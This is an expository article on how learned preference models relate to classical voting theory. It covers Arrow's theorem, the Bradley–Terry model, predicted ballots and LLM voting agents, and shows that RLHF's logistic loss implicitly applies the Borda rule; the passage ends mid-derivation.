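# Machine-learning-based social choice: what learned preference models change about classical voting theory

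## Voting theory and learned preference models

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision or ranking. Condorcet and Borda began it in the eighteenth century, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it grew rapidly in the twentieth with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Voting theory is the part of social choice theory that deals with ballots and the rules for counting them. A learned preference model is a statistical model fitted to people's past choices to predict what they would prefer among options they may never have judged.

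Machine-learning-based social choice combines voting theory with learned preference models. An organisation collects some judgments, fits a model to them, and then uses the model's predictions or scores in place of ballots and a count. The best-known case is the training of chatbots. Voting theorists have proved many results about what counting rules can and cannot achieve, and how much of this applies to learned models depends on the details of both the theorems and the models.

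### Options, profiles and rules

Voting theory starts from a fixed set of options for a group to choose among, such as candidates, policies or texts. Each voter ranks the options, possibly with ties. The ranking is complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (a voter who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). A preference profile is the list of these rankings, one per voter. An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a group choice, a group ranking or a lottery over options. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, separates rules that return a whole ranking, which economists call social welfare functions, from rules that return a single winner, called social choice functions.

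A small example shows how far two reasonable rules can diverge. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people who rank three colours. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Each cell below gives the number of voters who prefer the row's colour to the column's.

| | Red | Green | Blue | Borda total |
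|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Blue is one here, since it beats each rival by three votes to two. The Borda rule ranks options by how many pairwise comparisons they win, summed over all voters and rivals. With three options, this is equivalent to giving two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Red wins under Borda with 7 points to blue's 6, even though three of the five voters rank blue first.

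Red leads only because of its wins against green. Blue beats red three to two in their direct contest, but red collects five wins against green and blue only three. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard red as the wrong answer, but that isn't obvious. Red is nobody's last choice, while two people in five put blue at the bottom, and defenders of the Borda rule value this broad acceptability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), repeats the usual complaint that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. The profile alone cannot settle which colour should win, because that depends on what the vote is for, which somebody has to decide.

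Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Kenneth Arrow gave the standard illustration in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), with three voters and three courses of action, such as disarmament (A), cold war (B) and hot war (C). The first voter ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This majority cycle leaves the group without a best option, although every individual has one. The Borda rule produces a tie, with three points for each option.

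### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet, Borda and their successors mostly argued about particular voting rules. Arrow instead listed properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the now-standard version of his list, which has five conditions.

- Any profile allowed: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
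- A transitive group ranking: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity, also called the weak Pareto condition: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x strictly above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each voter ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the group ranks x against y the same way in both.
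- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preference, on every pair and in every profile, is automatically the group's strict preference.

The theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Instead of unanimity, Arrow's 1950 version required that an option not lose ground when voters raise it in their rankings, and that no group preference hold regardless of what voters want. He derived unanimity from these two conditions and independence.

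Arrow proved his impossibility theorem for two voters and three options as follows, assuming no ties on the ballots. Suppose the group ranks x over y in some profile where the first voter prefers x and the second prefers y. By independence, it does so in every profile with that disagreement. Now let the first voter rank x, y, z and the second y, z, x. The group ranks x over y by supposition and y over z by unanimity, so by transitivity it ranks x over z, although the second voter prefers z to x. By independence, the first voter then prevails whenever the two disagree in this way about x and z. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that the first voter also prevails on every other pair, and is therefore a dictator.

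A rule without a dictator must therefore declare a tie whenever the two voters disagree about a pair, but this also fails. Suppose the first voter ranks x, y, z and the second ranks z, x, y. They disagree about y and z and about x and z, so both pairs tie. By transitivity, x and y must tie too. But both voters prefer x to y, so unanimity requires the rule to rank x above y.

Independence is the least self-explanatory of the five conditions, and it is the one the Borda rule breaks. In the colours example, suppose the two supporters of red change their ranking to red, blue, green. No voter has changed their preference between red and blue, but the Borda totals become 8 for blue, 7 for red and 0 for green, so blue wins instead of red.

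Arrow defended independence of irrelevant alternatives with a story about a candidate who dies after the ballots are in. He argued that officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and get the same result among the survivors as if that person had never stood. He showed that points systems fail this test. In his example, two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. First place earns four points and last place earns one, so x wins with 10 points. If officials remove y, whom all three voters rank below x, and score the remaining candidates from three points down to one, x ties with z at 7 points each.

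The story of the candidate's death doesn't quite fit Arrow's condition. A death removes an option and leaves everyone's rankings of the others unchanged, whereas Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and varies the rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long dispute over whether Arrow confused the two. The Borda rule fails both requirements. If green is removed from the original five ballots, blue beats red by three to two. The distinction is largely technical for a fixed slate of candidates, but it matters a great deal when the list of options keeps changing.

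The political scientist Gerry Mackie also raises a substantive objection to independence. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would require the group's ranking of Gore against Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader. But Nader was on the ballot, and his standing relative to the other two was observable and, in the ordinary sense, relevant. In the colour example, a defender of Borda could argue likewise that two voters who put even green above blue have revealed something about how they feel about blue, though a rank position is weak evidence of how strongly anyone feels.

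One way to respond to the theorem is to give up a condition, as the Borda rule does with independence while keeping the rest. Another is to rule out some profiles in advance. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority comparison never cycles when the number of voters is odd and preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options lie along one line and each voter likes them less and less on either side of a personal favourite. The winner is then the median voter's favourite. The five colour voters fit this pattern, with red in the middle of the line, and the median favourite is blue. Whether real preferences are single-peaked depends on the subject. They are likely to be when people care about one thing, such as the cost of a project.

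### Honest ballots, and ballots without strengths

Arrow assumed that voters report their rankings honestly. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, two years later, dropped that assumption. Their result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, covers rules that always choose exactly one winner without using chance. If such a rule accepts any rankings over three or more options, and each option can win under some profile, then either one voter is a dictator or a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting their ranking. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter on the theorem, uses "manipulation" as a technical term for such misreporting, with no moral judgment. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting.

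The Borda rule is easy to manipulate. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D, with four points for first place down to one for last. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter insincerely moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was intended for honest people.

All these ballots are ordinal, meaning they record only which options a voter prefers, while cardinal preferences would also record by how much. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. He assumed that utility, the economist's term for how well an option serves a person, is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", mainly because there is no common unit for comparing people's utilities. Even if each person's strength of preference could be measured, there would be no basis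 for deciding how much of one person's gain outweighs another's loss.

Suppose the two supporters of red give red 10 and blue 0, while the three supporters of blue give blue 10 and red 9. Red wins by 47 to 30 in total. If we multiply the second group's scores by ten, each person's ranking and the ratios between their scores stay the same, but blue now wins by 300 to 290. Choosing between these results requires interpersonal comparability, economists' term for the ability to measure different people's gains on a common scale. Sen later showed that the impossibility survives if voters submit cardinal utilities that cannot be compared between people, so richer ballots are not enough without comparability.

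### Learned preference models

Statisticians approached preferences more practically. People can often tell which of two things is better, but little more. In *Paired Comparisons*, Ralph Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the notable applications. Tasters compare two samples or teams play each other, and the results are used to produce an overall ranking. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) describes a popular way to do this, which is to give each item a single number and sort the items by it.

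The Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects such numbers to choices. Write s(a) for the score of option a. The probability that a chooser picks a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because the differences stay the same. The formula can be read, as Halpern and colleagues do, as a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed underlying value, random noise disturbs it at the moment of choice, and the chooser takes whichever option then looks better. Noise with a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, yields exactly the logistic curve.

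The formula cannot represent a majority cycle. If the odds are two to one for a over b and two to one for b over c, the odds for a over c must be four to one. When the model is fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from Arrow's three voters, it gives A, B and C the same score and predicts even odds for every pair, although the voters split two to one on each.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice one minimises the logistic loss, which for each recorded comparison is

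log(1 + exp(−(s(winner) − s(loser)))),

summed over the whole data set. A comparison in which the winner already leads by two points adds about 0.13 to the sum. If the winner trails by two points, it adds about 2.13. The pressure is thus mostly on the cases that the scores get wrong. With only red and blue in play and a split of three to two for blue, the loss is smallest when the model's probability for blue is exactly three fifths, which puts blue ahead by the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41 points.

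In the colour example, the 0.41 reflects a division among five people, each of whom is perfectly sure. The figure would be the same if one undecided person had answered five times and wavered. A model with one shared score per option can't distinguish these cases. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the common practice is to treat conflicting answers as noisy observations of a single underlying truth. This is harmless for tasks on which people largely agree. Where they disagree, the fitted scores are a compromise between their views, whether or not the person fitting the model intended one. Fitting a separate model to each person's choices keeps the disagreement visible, but the preferences still have to be aggregated.

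The methods described so far need data on every option they score. A rating method can also predict scores for new options if it makes the score a function of an option's features. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes an early version by A. Springall, in which the logarithm of an option's strength (the score s in the formula above) is a weighted sum of measured characteristics, and the statistician estimates the weights. Suppose a panel has compared twenty recipes that differ in sugar and acidity. The statistician can use the comparisons to estimate a weight for each characteristic, then use those weights to score a twenty-first recipe that nobody has tasted. The accuracy of that score depends on whether sugar and acidity were the right things to measure and whether the new recipe resembles the old ones.

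Modern systems replace the weighted sum with a neural network that reads the option itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that already writes fluent answers. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. The developers fit a reward model to these choices, usually with the logistic loss above, and it gives any answer to any prompt a single score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large share of the model's output from one answer to the other. Halpern and colleagues note that in an idealised setting, with unlimited comparisons and a score for each answer that can be set independently, the fitted scores rank answers exactly as the Borda rule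 would.

### The assumptions that learning touches

Arrow described his problem as passing from "a set of known individual tastes" to social decisions, so he took complete ballots as given. A learned model has only sparse comparisons from a small sample of people and must extrapolate from them. For language models, according to Halpern and colleagues, this means extrapolating to answers, prompts and people not in the data, all at once. The preference profile that a voting rule would need is therefore mostly predicted, if it exists at all.

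Arrow's rule is also explicit, so anyone can write it down before the votes come in and check the count afterwards. A reward model reconciles conflicting judgments while minimising a loss, which its builders generally think of as estimation. It outputs numerical scores, whereas a classical ballot gives only an order. The gaps between scores don't always measure strength of preference, the information Arrow excluded, even though they look as if they do. In the case of five resolute voters split three to two, the gap reflects how the voters divided, not how strongly they felt.

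Arrow's alternatives are fixed before anyone votes, while a language model generates its possible answers, which are effectively unlimited. In the classical picture, somebody has also already settled who votes, on what, and by which rule. Arrow acknowledged that his conditions were value judgments, and he thought the same of any decision about which preferences should count. With a learned model, decisions of this kind are part of the specification. Before fitting starts, somebody has to choose whom to ask, what to ask them, which features and class of model to use, and how much weight each answer gets.

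## Ballots that are predicted instead of cast

A predicted ballot is a vote or ranking that a learned preference model attributes to a person who never gave it. Organisers use predicted ballots in three situations. If a voter has ranked only some of the options, a model can fill in the rest. If decisions come up too quickly or too often for a vote, models of the voters can make them, which computer scientists call virtual democracy. An AI agent can also take part in votes and discussions for an absent person, including on subjects that person has never mentioned to it. Organisers can use an ordinary counting rule in all three situations, but some or all of the information they count is guessed.

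### Filling in partial ballots

Many voters stop ranking after their first or second choice. Under the single transferable vote, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and pass those ballots to the next candidate named on them. A ballot that names nobody else drops out of the count. Doucette (2014), in *Imputation, Social Choice, and Partial Preferences*, proposed completing such ballots with machine learning. His method trains a classifier to predict second preferences from first preferences, using the ballots that list at least two, and applies it to the ballots that list only one. It then does the same for third preferences, and so on. This assumes that voters whose stated preferences agree would also agree on the preferences they left out.

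Suppose 900 voters put X first, 700 put Y first and 500 put Z first, so Z is eliminated. Of the 500 Z voters, 60 put Y second, 40 put X second and 400 named no second choice. The winner depends on how those 400 ballots are handled.

| Treatment of the 400 incomplete ballots | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 940 | 760 | X |
| Give all of them the commoner second choice | 940 | 1,160 | Y |
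| Split them 60 to 40, like the completed ones | 1,100 | 1,000 | X |

A classifier that always returns the likeliest answer follows the middle row. In effect, the 100 Z voters who named a second choice vote on how the other 400 will count, and the winner gets all 400. Doucette proved a general version of this. When voters rank their top few candidates and leave the rest blank, completing the ballots with a classifier is equivalent to holding an election among the possible completions, with the existing ballots as the votes. Choosing a learning method therefore means choosing a voting rule that is applied before the official one. Dropping the incomplete ballots is also a policy choice, and it is not obviously better.

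Doucette tested his method on ballots from ten real elections. It recovered the correct winner in more than 90 per cent of runs, and its errors in candidates' Borda scores were typically below 1 per cent. That is good for a statistical method, but the rate of wrong winners could be nearly one in ten, which is too high for a public election.

### Virtual democracy

Doucette's voters had seen the candidates, but in virtual democracy people give their opinions before the options exist. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built the best-known example from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Their procedure has four steps.

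1. Collect comparisons. The data set holds 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Twenty-three numbers describe each option, including counts of 20 types of character (a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a dog), whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. Fit a separate model to each person. An option's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the probability of choosing x over z is Φ(w·x − w·z), where w is the person's list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry with normal noise in place of Gumbel noise.
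3. Summarise. The system averages the 1.3 million lists of weights into one, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult them all.
4. Decide. When a dilemma arises, the system scores the available options with the average weights and takes the highest.

Fourteen answers are too few to determine 23 weights, because many sets of weights will usually fit all of a person's answers but disagree about the next case. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters and only ten features, Noothigattu and colleagues found that the learned models picked the right group winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent with 100. They expected much of the noise in the individual models to cancel out in the later steps.

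Step four uses no voting rule, and they proved that it doesn't need one. When a single Thurstone–Mosteller model generates the profile, the option with the highest score wins or ties for first under every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising on somebody's ballot. Borda, plurality and most other familiar rules qualify. The highest-scoring option wins because, if *a* scores higher than *b*, any ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped, so no such rule can elect *b* without also electing *a*.

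The voting rules agree here because step three averages the voters' models into one. No single model of this kind can reproduce the five colour voters of the previous section, on whom Borda and majority comparison disagree. The averaging is also a slightly odd voting rule in itself, because it gives more influence to voters with larger weights. Suppose two options differ in one feature, to which two voters give a weight of 0.5 and a third gives −2. Two of the three voters probably favour the option with more of that feature, but the average weight is (0.5 + 0.5 − 2)/3, or about −0.33, so the system picks the other option. A large weight here means that a person chose very consistently in a handful of dilemmas, which is a weak reason to give them more influence.

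On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model agreed with a Borda count over the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure what the averaging loses, but not whether the models choose as the people would, since nobody knows what 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in a new dilemma.

412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, offered a more favourable setting. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, developed with the charity, that recommends which organisation should receive each donation. The voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who know the work. Many of them answered about 100 comparisons, and models fitted to their answers predicted further comparisons with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. For each donation, the system predicts every voter's ranking of hundreds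 of possible recipients and combines the rankings with the Borda rule. The stakeholders themselves set how much each group's rankings count.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) is a borderline case because its method uses people's preferences without predicting ballots or holding a vote. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe it, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient, and the researchers fitted one weight per type. The weights only break ties between matchings that give kidneys to equally many patients. Noothigattu and colleagues also object to reading the weights as social value, because a 0.9 probability that people prefer a young patient to an old one doesn't imply that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much.

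Later work often treats each country as a single voter. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) fitted one Moral Machine model per country, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) does the same. This provides far more data per voter but hides all disagreement within a country. The 2024 paper responded to the criticism that virtual democracy gives majorities too much weight, since the same 51 per cent of voters could win every round and so get every decision. Rules that share out decisions proportionally over many rounds led to much fairer outcomes than a single model trained on everyone's answers, except where the countries already largely agreed.

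### Which rules tolerate wrong predictions

The food-rescue system counts individual predicted rankings, so the choice of rule matters again. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) examines which rules tend to give the same result on predicted rankings as on the true ones.

Prediction errors can be modelled by assuming that each voter has a true ranking, that the prediction varies randomly around it, and that errors for different voters are independent. The probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order and φ lies between 0 and 1. Predictions are nearly perfect when φ is close to 0 and completely random when φ is 1. This is the Mallows model, which statisticians normally use for voters who misperceive one shared truth. The prediction swaps two neighbours in the true ranking with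 probability φ/(1 + φ), which is 10 per cent when φ is one ninth. At that noise level, it hardly ever swaps options that are far apart.

Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda rule is robust under these assumptions. If two options' average scores are far enough apart on the true ballots, the chance that the predictions reverse them shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, no pair changed places when φ was 0.3 or below. With more noise, reversals became rare as the gap in scores grew.

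Their negative result concerns rules that follow pairwise majorities whenever these form a ranking without cycles. In a numerical version of their construction, 520 of 1,000 voters rank A first and B second, while 480 rank B first and A last. The other eight options appear in the same order on every ballot. A beats every rival by 520 to 480 and is the Condorcet winner. If the predictions swap neighbouring options 10 per cent of the time, about 52 of A's supporters are predicted to prefer B. Almost none of B's supporters are predicted to prefer A, because they rank the two nine places apart. B therefore wins the predicted contest by about 532 to 468.

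Swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot barely affects the Borda count, because it changes each one's score by only one point out of a possible nine. Borda is robust in the sense that it picks the same winner from the predicted ballots as from the true ones. But on the true ballots B already leads A by 8,480 points to 4,680. Anyone who thinks A ought to win, because 52 per cent of voters prefer it to every rival, gets the wrong winner from Borda even with perfect predictions. The theorem is a good reason to choose Borda for people who had no strong view between the two kinds of rule, and a food charity may well be in that position.

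### Predicted votes in online consultations

Online consultations need far more prediction than the food charity does. On platforms such as Polis, Remesh and Make, participants submit short proposals and vote on other people's, but nobody can read them all. In a September 2026 benchmark, the largest consultation, on the future of Europe, has 54,421 participants, 4,366 proposals and 892,273 votes, under 0.4 per cent of the possible votes. Platforms fill in the missing votes before they look for groups of opinion or points of consensus. Polis, for instance, uses each proposal's average vote.

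In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) built this benchmark from 14 consultations: seven from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make. They trained models on 70 per cent of the votes in each, tuned them on 15 per cent and tested them on the rest. The methods included matching participants with similar voting records, a graph neural network and, on three smaller data sets, a language model given each person's earlier votes.

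They measured accuracy as the average of two success rates, one for votes in favour and one for votes against. They also computed a 95 per cent confidence interval for each proposal's approval rate from the votes people actually cast, and checked whether the rate still fell inside it once predicted votes were added. Accuracy explained about 5 per cent of the variation in the share of proposals that passed this check (R² = 0.05). The graph network was the most accurate method overall but came fifth on this check. No method kept 95 per cent of proposals within their intervals on any data set. Collecting more votes per participant raised accuracy but left the share of proposals within their intervals largely unchanged.

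In an illustration from the same work, a model predicts 75 per cent of held-out votes correctly, yet one proposal's approval falls from 80 to 40 per cent. For that to happen, the model must get at least 40 in every 100 votes on the proposal wrong, nearly all in the same direction. The 75 per cent covers all the proposals together, so better predictions on other proposals can hide these errors.

The approval test is strict. It assumes that the people who voted on a proposal are typical of those who didn't, so it could penalize a model that correctly predicts a difference between them. The interval is also very narrow for a proposal with thousands of votes. But Lequeu and colleagues also found large errors on a second measure, which compares predicted approval with held-out votes inside each demographic group and uses the group with the largest error for each proposal. Even the best method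 was off by 21.7 points on average. Some of that error is probably due to chance, because the groups are small, but chance would have to explain much of it for the result to be acceptable.

### Agents that vote for absent people

In *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, Grandi (2018) proposed giving every citizen a "voting avatar" that follows debates and votes on their behalf. He was worried about low turnout. When Madrid asked its citizens to vote online on renovating a major square, 8 per cent took part.

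Habermolt is a public website that tries something similar (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins discussions on its own initiative. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks candidate statements. The site then picks a winning statement by the Schulze method, one of the pairwise-majority rules that Kahng and colleagues found fragile. When somebody adds a statement, the site fills in the ballots without any evidence about the voters, placing the statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider.

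Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they first interviewed the user on the topic. Average similarity within a discussion was 0.745 with notes and 0.649 with interviews, on a measure of textual similarity where 1 is the closest possible match. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The average was 0.747 for agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, and longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the language model's default view. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already hold more unusual views.

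Users can correct their agents at any time, and the site emails them weekly to suggest it. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, 8 revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but people who delegated to avoid paying attention would also be likely to leave their agents' opinions unrevised.

Other researchers test such "digital twins" against people's real choices. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 choices between policy proposals by 267 Brazilians. They fine-tuned six language models on half of the participants and used them to predict the other half's choices from demographic descriptions. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for graduates than for people without a degree.

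Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) ran a larger test in October 2026, described in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B profiles of real respondents to American election surveys and asked how each person voted for president. The profiles listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For the 5,141 respondents of 2020, Claude predicted 84.8 per cent of votes correctly and Llama 85.8 per cent. Their totals for the Democratic candidate were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 points, respectively.

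The errors for particular groups were much larger. Claude underestimated men's Democratic vote by 10.6 points in 2020 and overestimated women's by 3.5 points, and it made the same kind of error in 2012 and 2016. The gap it predicted between men and women was about three times the real one. Both models were within a point for Black respondents but overestimated the Democratic vote of Native American respondents by more than 13 points, though the sample included only 89 Native Americans.

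More information about a voter did not always help. When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the profiles, the largest gender error fell by 42 per cent for Claude and 22 per cent for Llama. But removing race raised the average error across racial groups by over 40 per cent. Neither change had much effect on individual accuracy. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial community roughly doubled its error for Native Americans, from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

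### Whether an accurate prediction can stand in for a vote

The argument for replacing cast ballots with predicted ones is that individual errors cancel out. If a model is right about most people and its errors are unrelated, some errors will favour one side and some the other, so with thousands of voters the total should be about right.

Suppose a model is wrong about 15 per cent of 5,000 voters, with each mistake equally likely to go either way. If the mistakes are independent, the predicted share of the vote will typically be off by about half a point. Now let the mistakes be slightly correlated. If v is the variance of the error on one vote and r the correlation between two voters' errors, the variance of the average error over n voters is

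v/n + (1 − 1/n)·r·v.

Only the first term vanishes as n grows. Even when r is 0.05, the typical error is almost 9 points, and increasing the number of voters from five thousand to five million would barely reduce it.

Even independent errors can distort the result. If a fraction p of people approve of a proposal and the model is right about a fraction a of them and a fraction b of the opponents, the predicted approval rate tends towards p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b). With 80 per cent approval and 75 per cent accuracy on both sides, the predicted rate is 65 per cent, which is still a majority but a much smaller one than the real one. When the two accuracies differ, the predicted majority can be the wrong one, as it was for A and B above, where the errors were independent but almost all of them were in predictions for A's supporters.

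Evidence from language models suggests that prediction errors are correlated across voters. Qi and colleagues queried each model five times per voter, and Claude gave the same answer all five times for over 99 per cent of respondents. Taking the majority of the five answers did not change the group errors. This is expected when one model fills in every ballot, because a mistaken assumption in the model about men affects its predictions for all of them. Separate models fitted to each person's own answers, as in the food-rescue system, should have more nearly independent errors, although nobody has measured this for that system.

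Replacing cast ballots with predicted ones is therefore easiest to defend when the voters are few and well sampled, the decisions are frequent and small, and somebody will notice a bad one. It is hardest to defend for close contests and for claims about what a particular group wants. Even if the predictions are accurate, the people concerned may not have agreed to be represented by a model.

Defenders of prediction can fairly reply that full turnout is seldom the alternative, and that an 8 per cent turnout has its own biases. But a cheaper option is to ask a random sample. Four hundred real votes from randomly chosen people give a share with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, without a model, provided that those chosen answer. Predicted ballots have to improve on that. Gudiño and colleagues made this comparison for their 267 participants and found that a random sample supplemented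 with predictions came closer to the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

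## The voting rule inside a training loss

The food charity's system counts its predicted ballots with the Borda rule. RLHF has no separate counting step, but its reward model gives each answer only one score. When two annotators disagree about a pair of answers, the scores can match only one annotator's preference or be tied, so fitting them amounts to applying a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules. For the logistic loss, that rule is Borda in the idealised setting mentioned earlier.

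### The Borda theorem

If a data set contains equally many comparisons of every pair of options, and the model can set each option's score independently, the scores that minimise the logistic loss rank the options by their Borda totals.

To prove this, write p(a,c) for the share of comparisons between a and c that a wins, s(a) for the score of a, and σ for the logistic function. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

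L = −Σ p(a,c) · log σ(s(a) − s(c)),

summed over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Differentiating with respect to s(a) gives the condition

Σ [σ(s(a) − s(c)) − p(a,c)] = 0,

summed over the rivals c of a. In words, the wins that the model predicts for a, added up over its rivals, equal the wins that a actually has. The actual wins are a's Borda total divided by the number of voters, which we can call B(a).

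Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − s(c)) over all options c, including a itself. At t = s(a), the term for a is σ(0) = ½, so the condition becomes f(s(a)) = B(a) + ½. Because f is strictly increasing and the same for every option, one option has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda total.

The proof does not require people to choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The shares p(a,c) can come from any electorate, including one with majority cycles. The proof needs a finite minimum, which exists when a chain of recorded wins leads from every option to every other, as *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) explains. If one option never loses, the training loss keeps falling as that option's score rises without limit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) handles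 this case by adding a small penalty on squared scores. The penalty guarantees a single finite solution and adds another increasing term to f, so the theorem still holds.

The result is much older than RLHF. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed the model in the late 1920s to rate players in tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo already had the equation setting predicted wins equal to actual wins, though he and several later writers assumed that the model had generated the outcomes. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) applied his method to scores derived from ballots, where that assumption can fail. In *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009), Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the theorem in essentially the form above, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to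 RLHF.

### The five colour voters

In the colour example, two people rank red over green over blue and three rank blue over red over green. With green's score fixed at 0, the best fit gives red about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. The model therefore scores red above blue, although three of the five voters prefer blue.

| Comparison | Share of voters | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
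| Blue over red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model gets all three pairwise predictions wrong, but its total for each option matches the voters' total. Red wins 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 comparisons among the voters and 0.82 + 0.58 = 1.4 in the model. Blue wins 1.2 in both. The model must give red a high score to account for its unanimous win over green, and because red has only one score, this also places it above blue.

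Without green, the same loss puts blue ahead by 0.41 points. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) distinguishes between fitting one pair alone and fitting several pairs with one set of scores. The logistic loss always follows the majority in the first case and produces the Borda ranking only in the second. A developer who checks the method on isolated pairs will see majority rule and could easily assume that it holds for the whole ranking.

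### Small choices that change the rule

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's answer. Every share p(a,c) then becomes 0 or 1, and an option's total is the number of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking options by this number is the Copeland rule, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model fitted to majority labels follows it. Blue now comes first with two wins, red has one and green has none. Red's unanimous victory over green counts the same as each of blue's three-to-two victories. Since blue never loses under these labels, the fit needs a penalty or early stopping to keep blue's score finite.

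Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take majority votes in this way, treating the size of the majority as noise. This step replaces Borda with a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward modelling to finding a Copeland winner, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues identify it with Borda. The 2024 paper's worked example explains this apparent contradiction. In it, one option beats another always, never or exactly half the time, and Borda and Copeland give the same ranking on such data.

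The choice of pairs matters too. Developers often have a language model generate both answers in a comparison. If they draw the two independently from the same distribution, an answer's Borda score becomes the chance that a random person prefers it to a random draw. An answer gains more from beating common rivals than from beating rare ones. Suppose green makes up a share g of the draws in the colour example. Counting a colour drawn against itself as a tie, red's score exceeds blue's by

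0.5g − 0.1.

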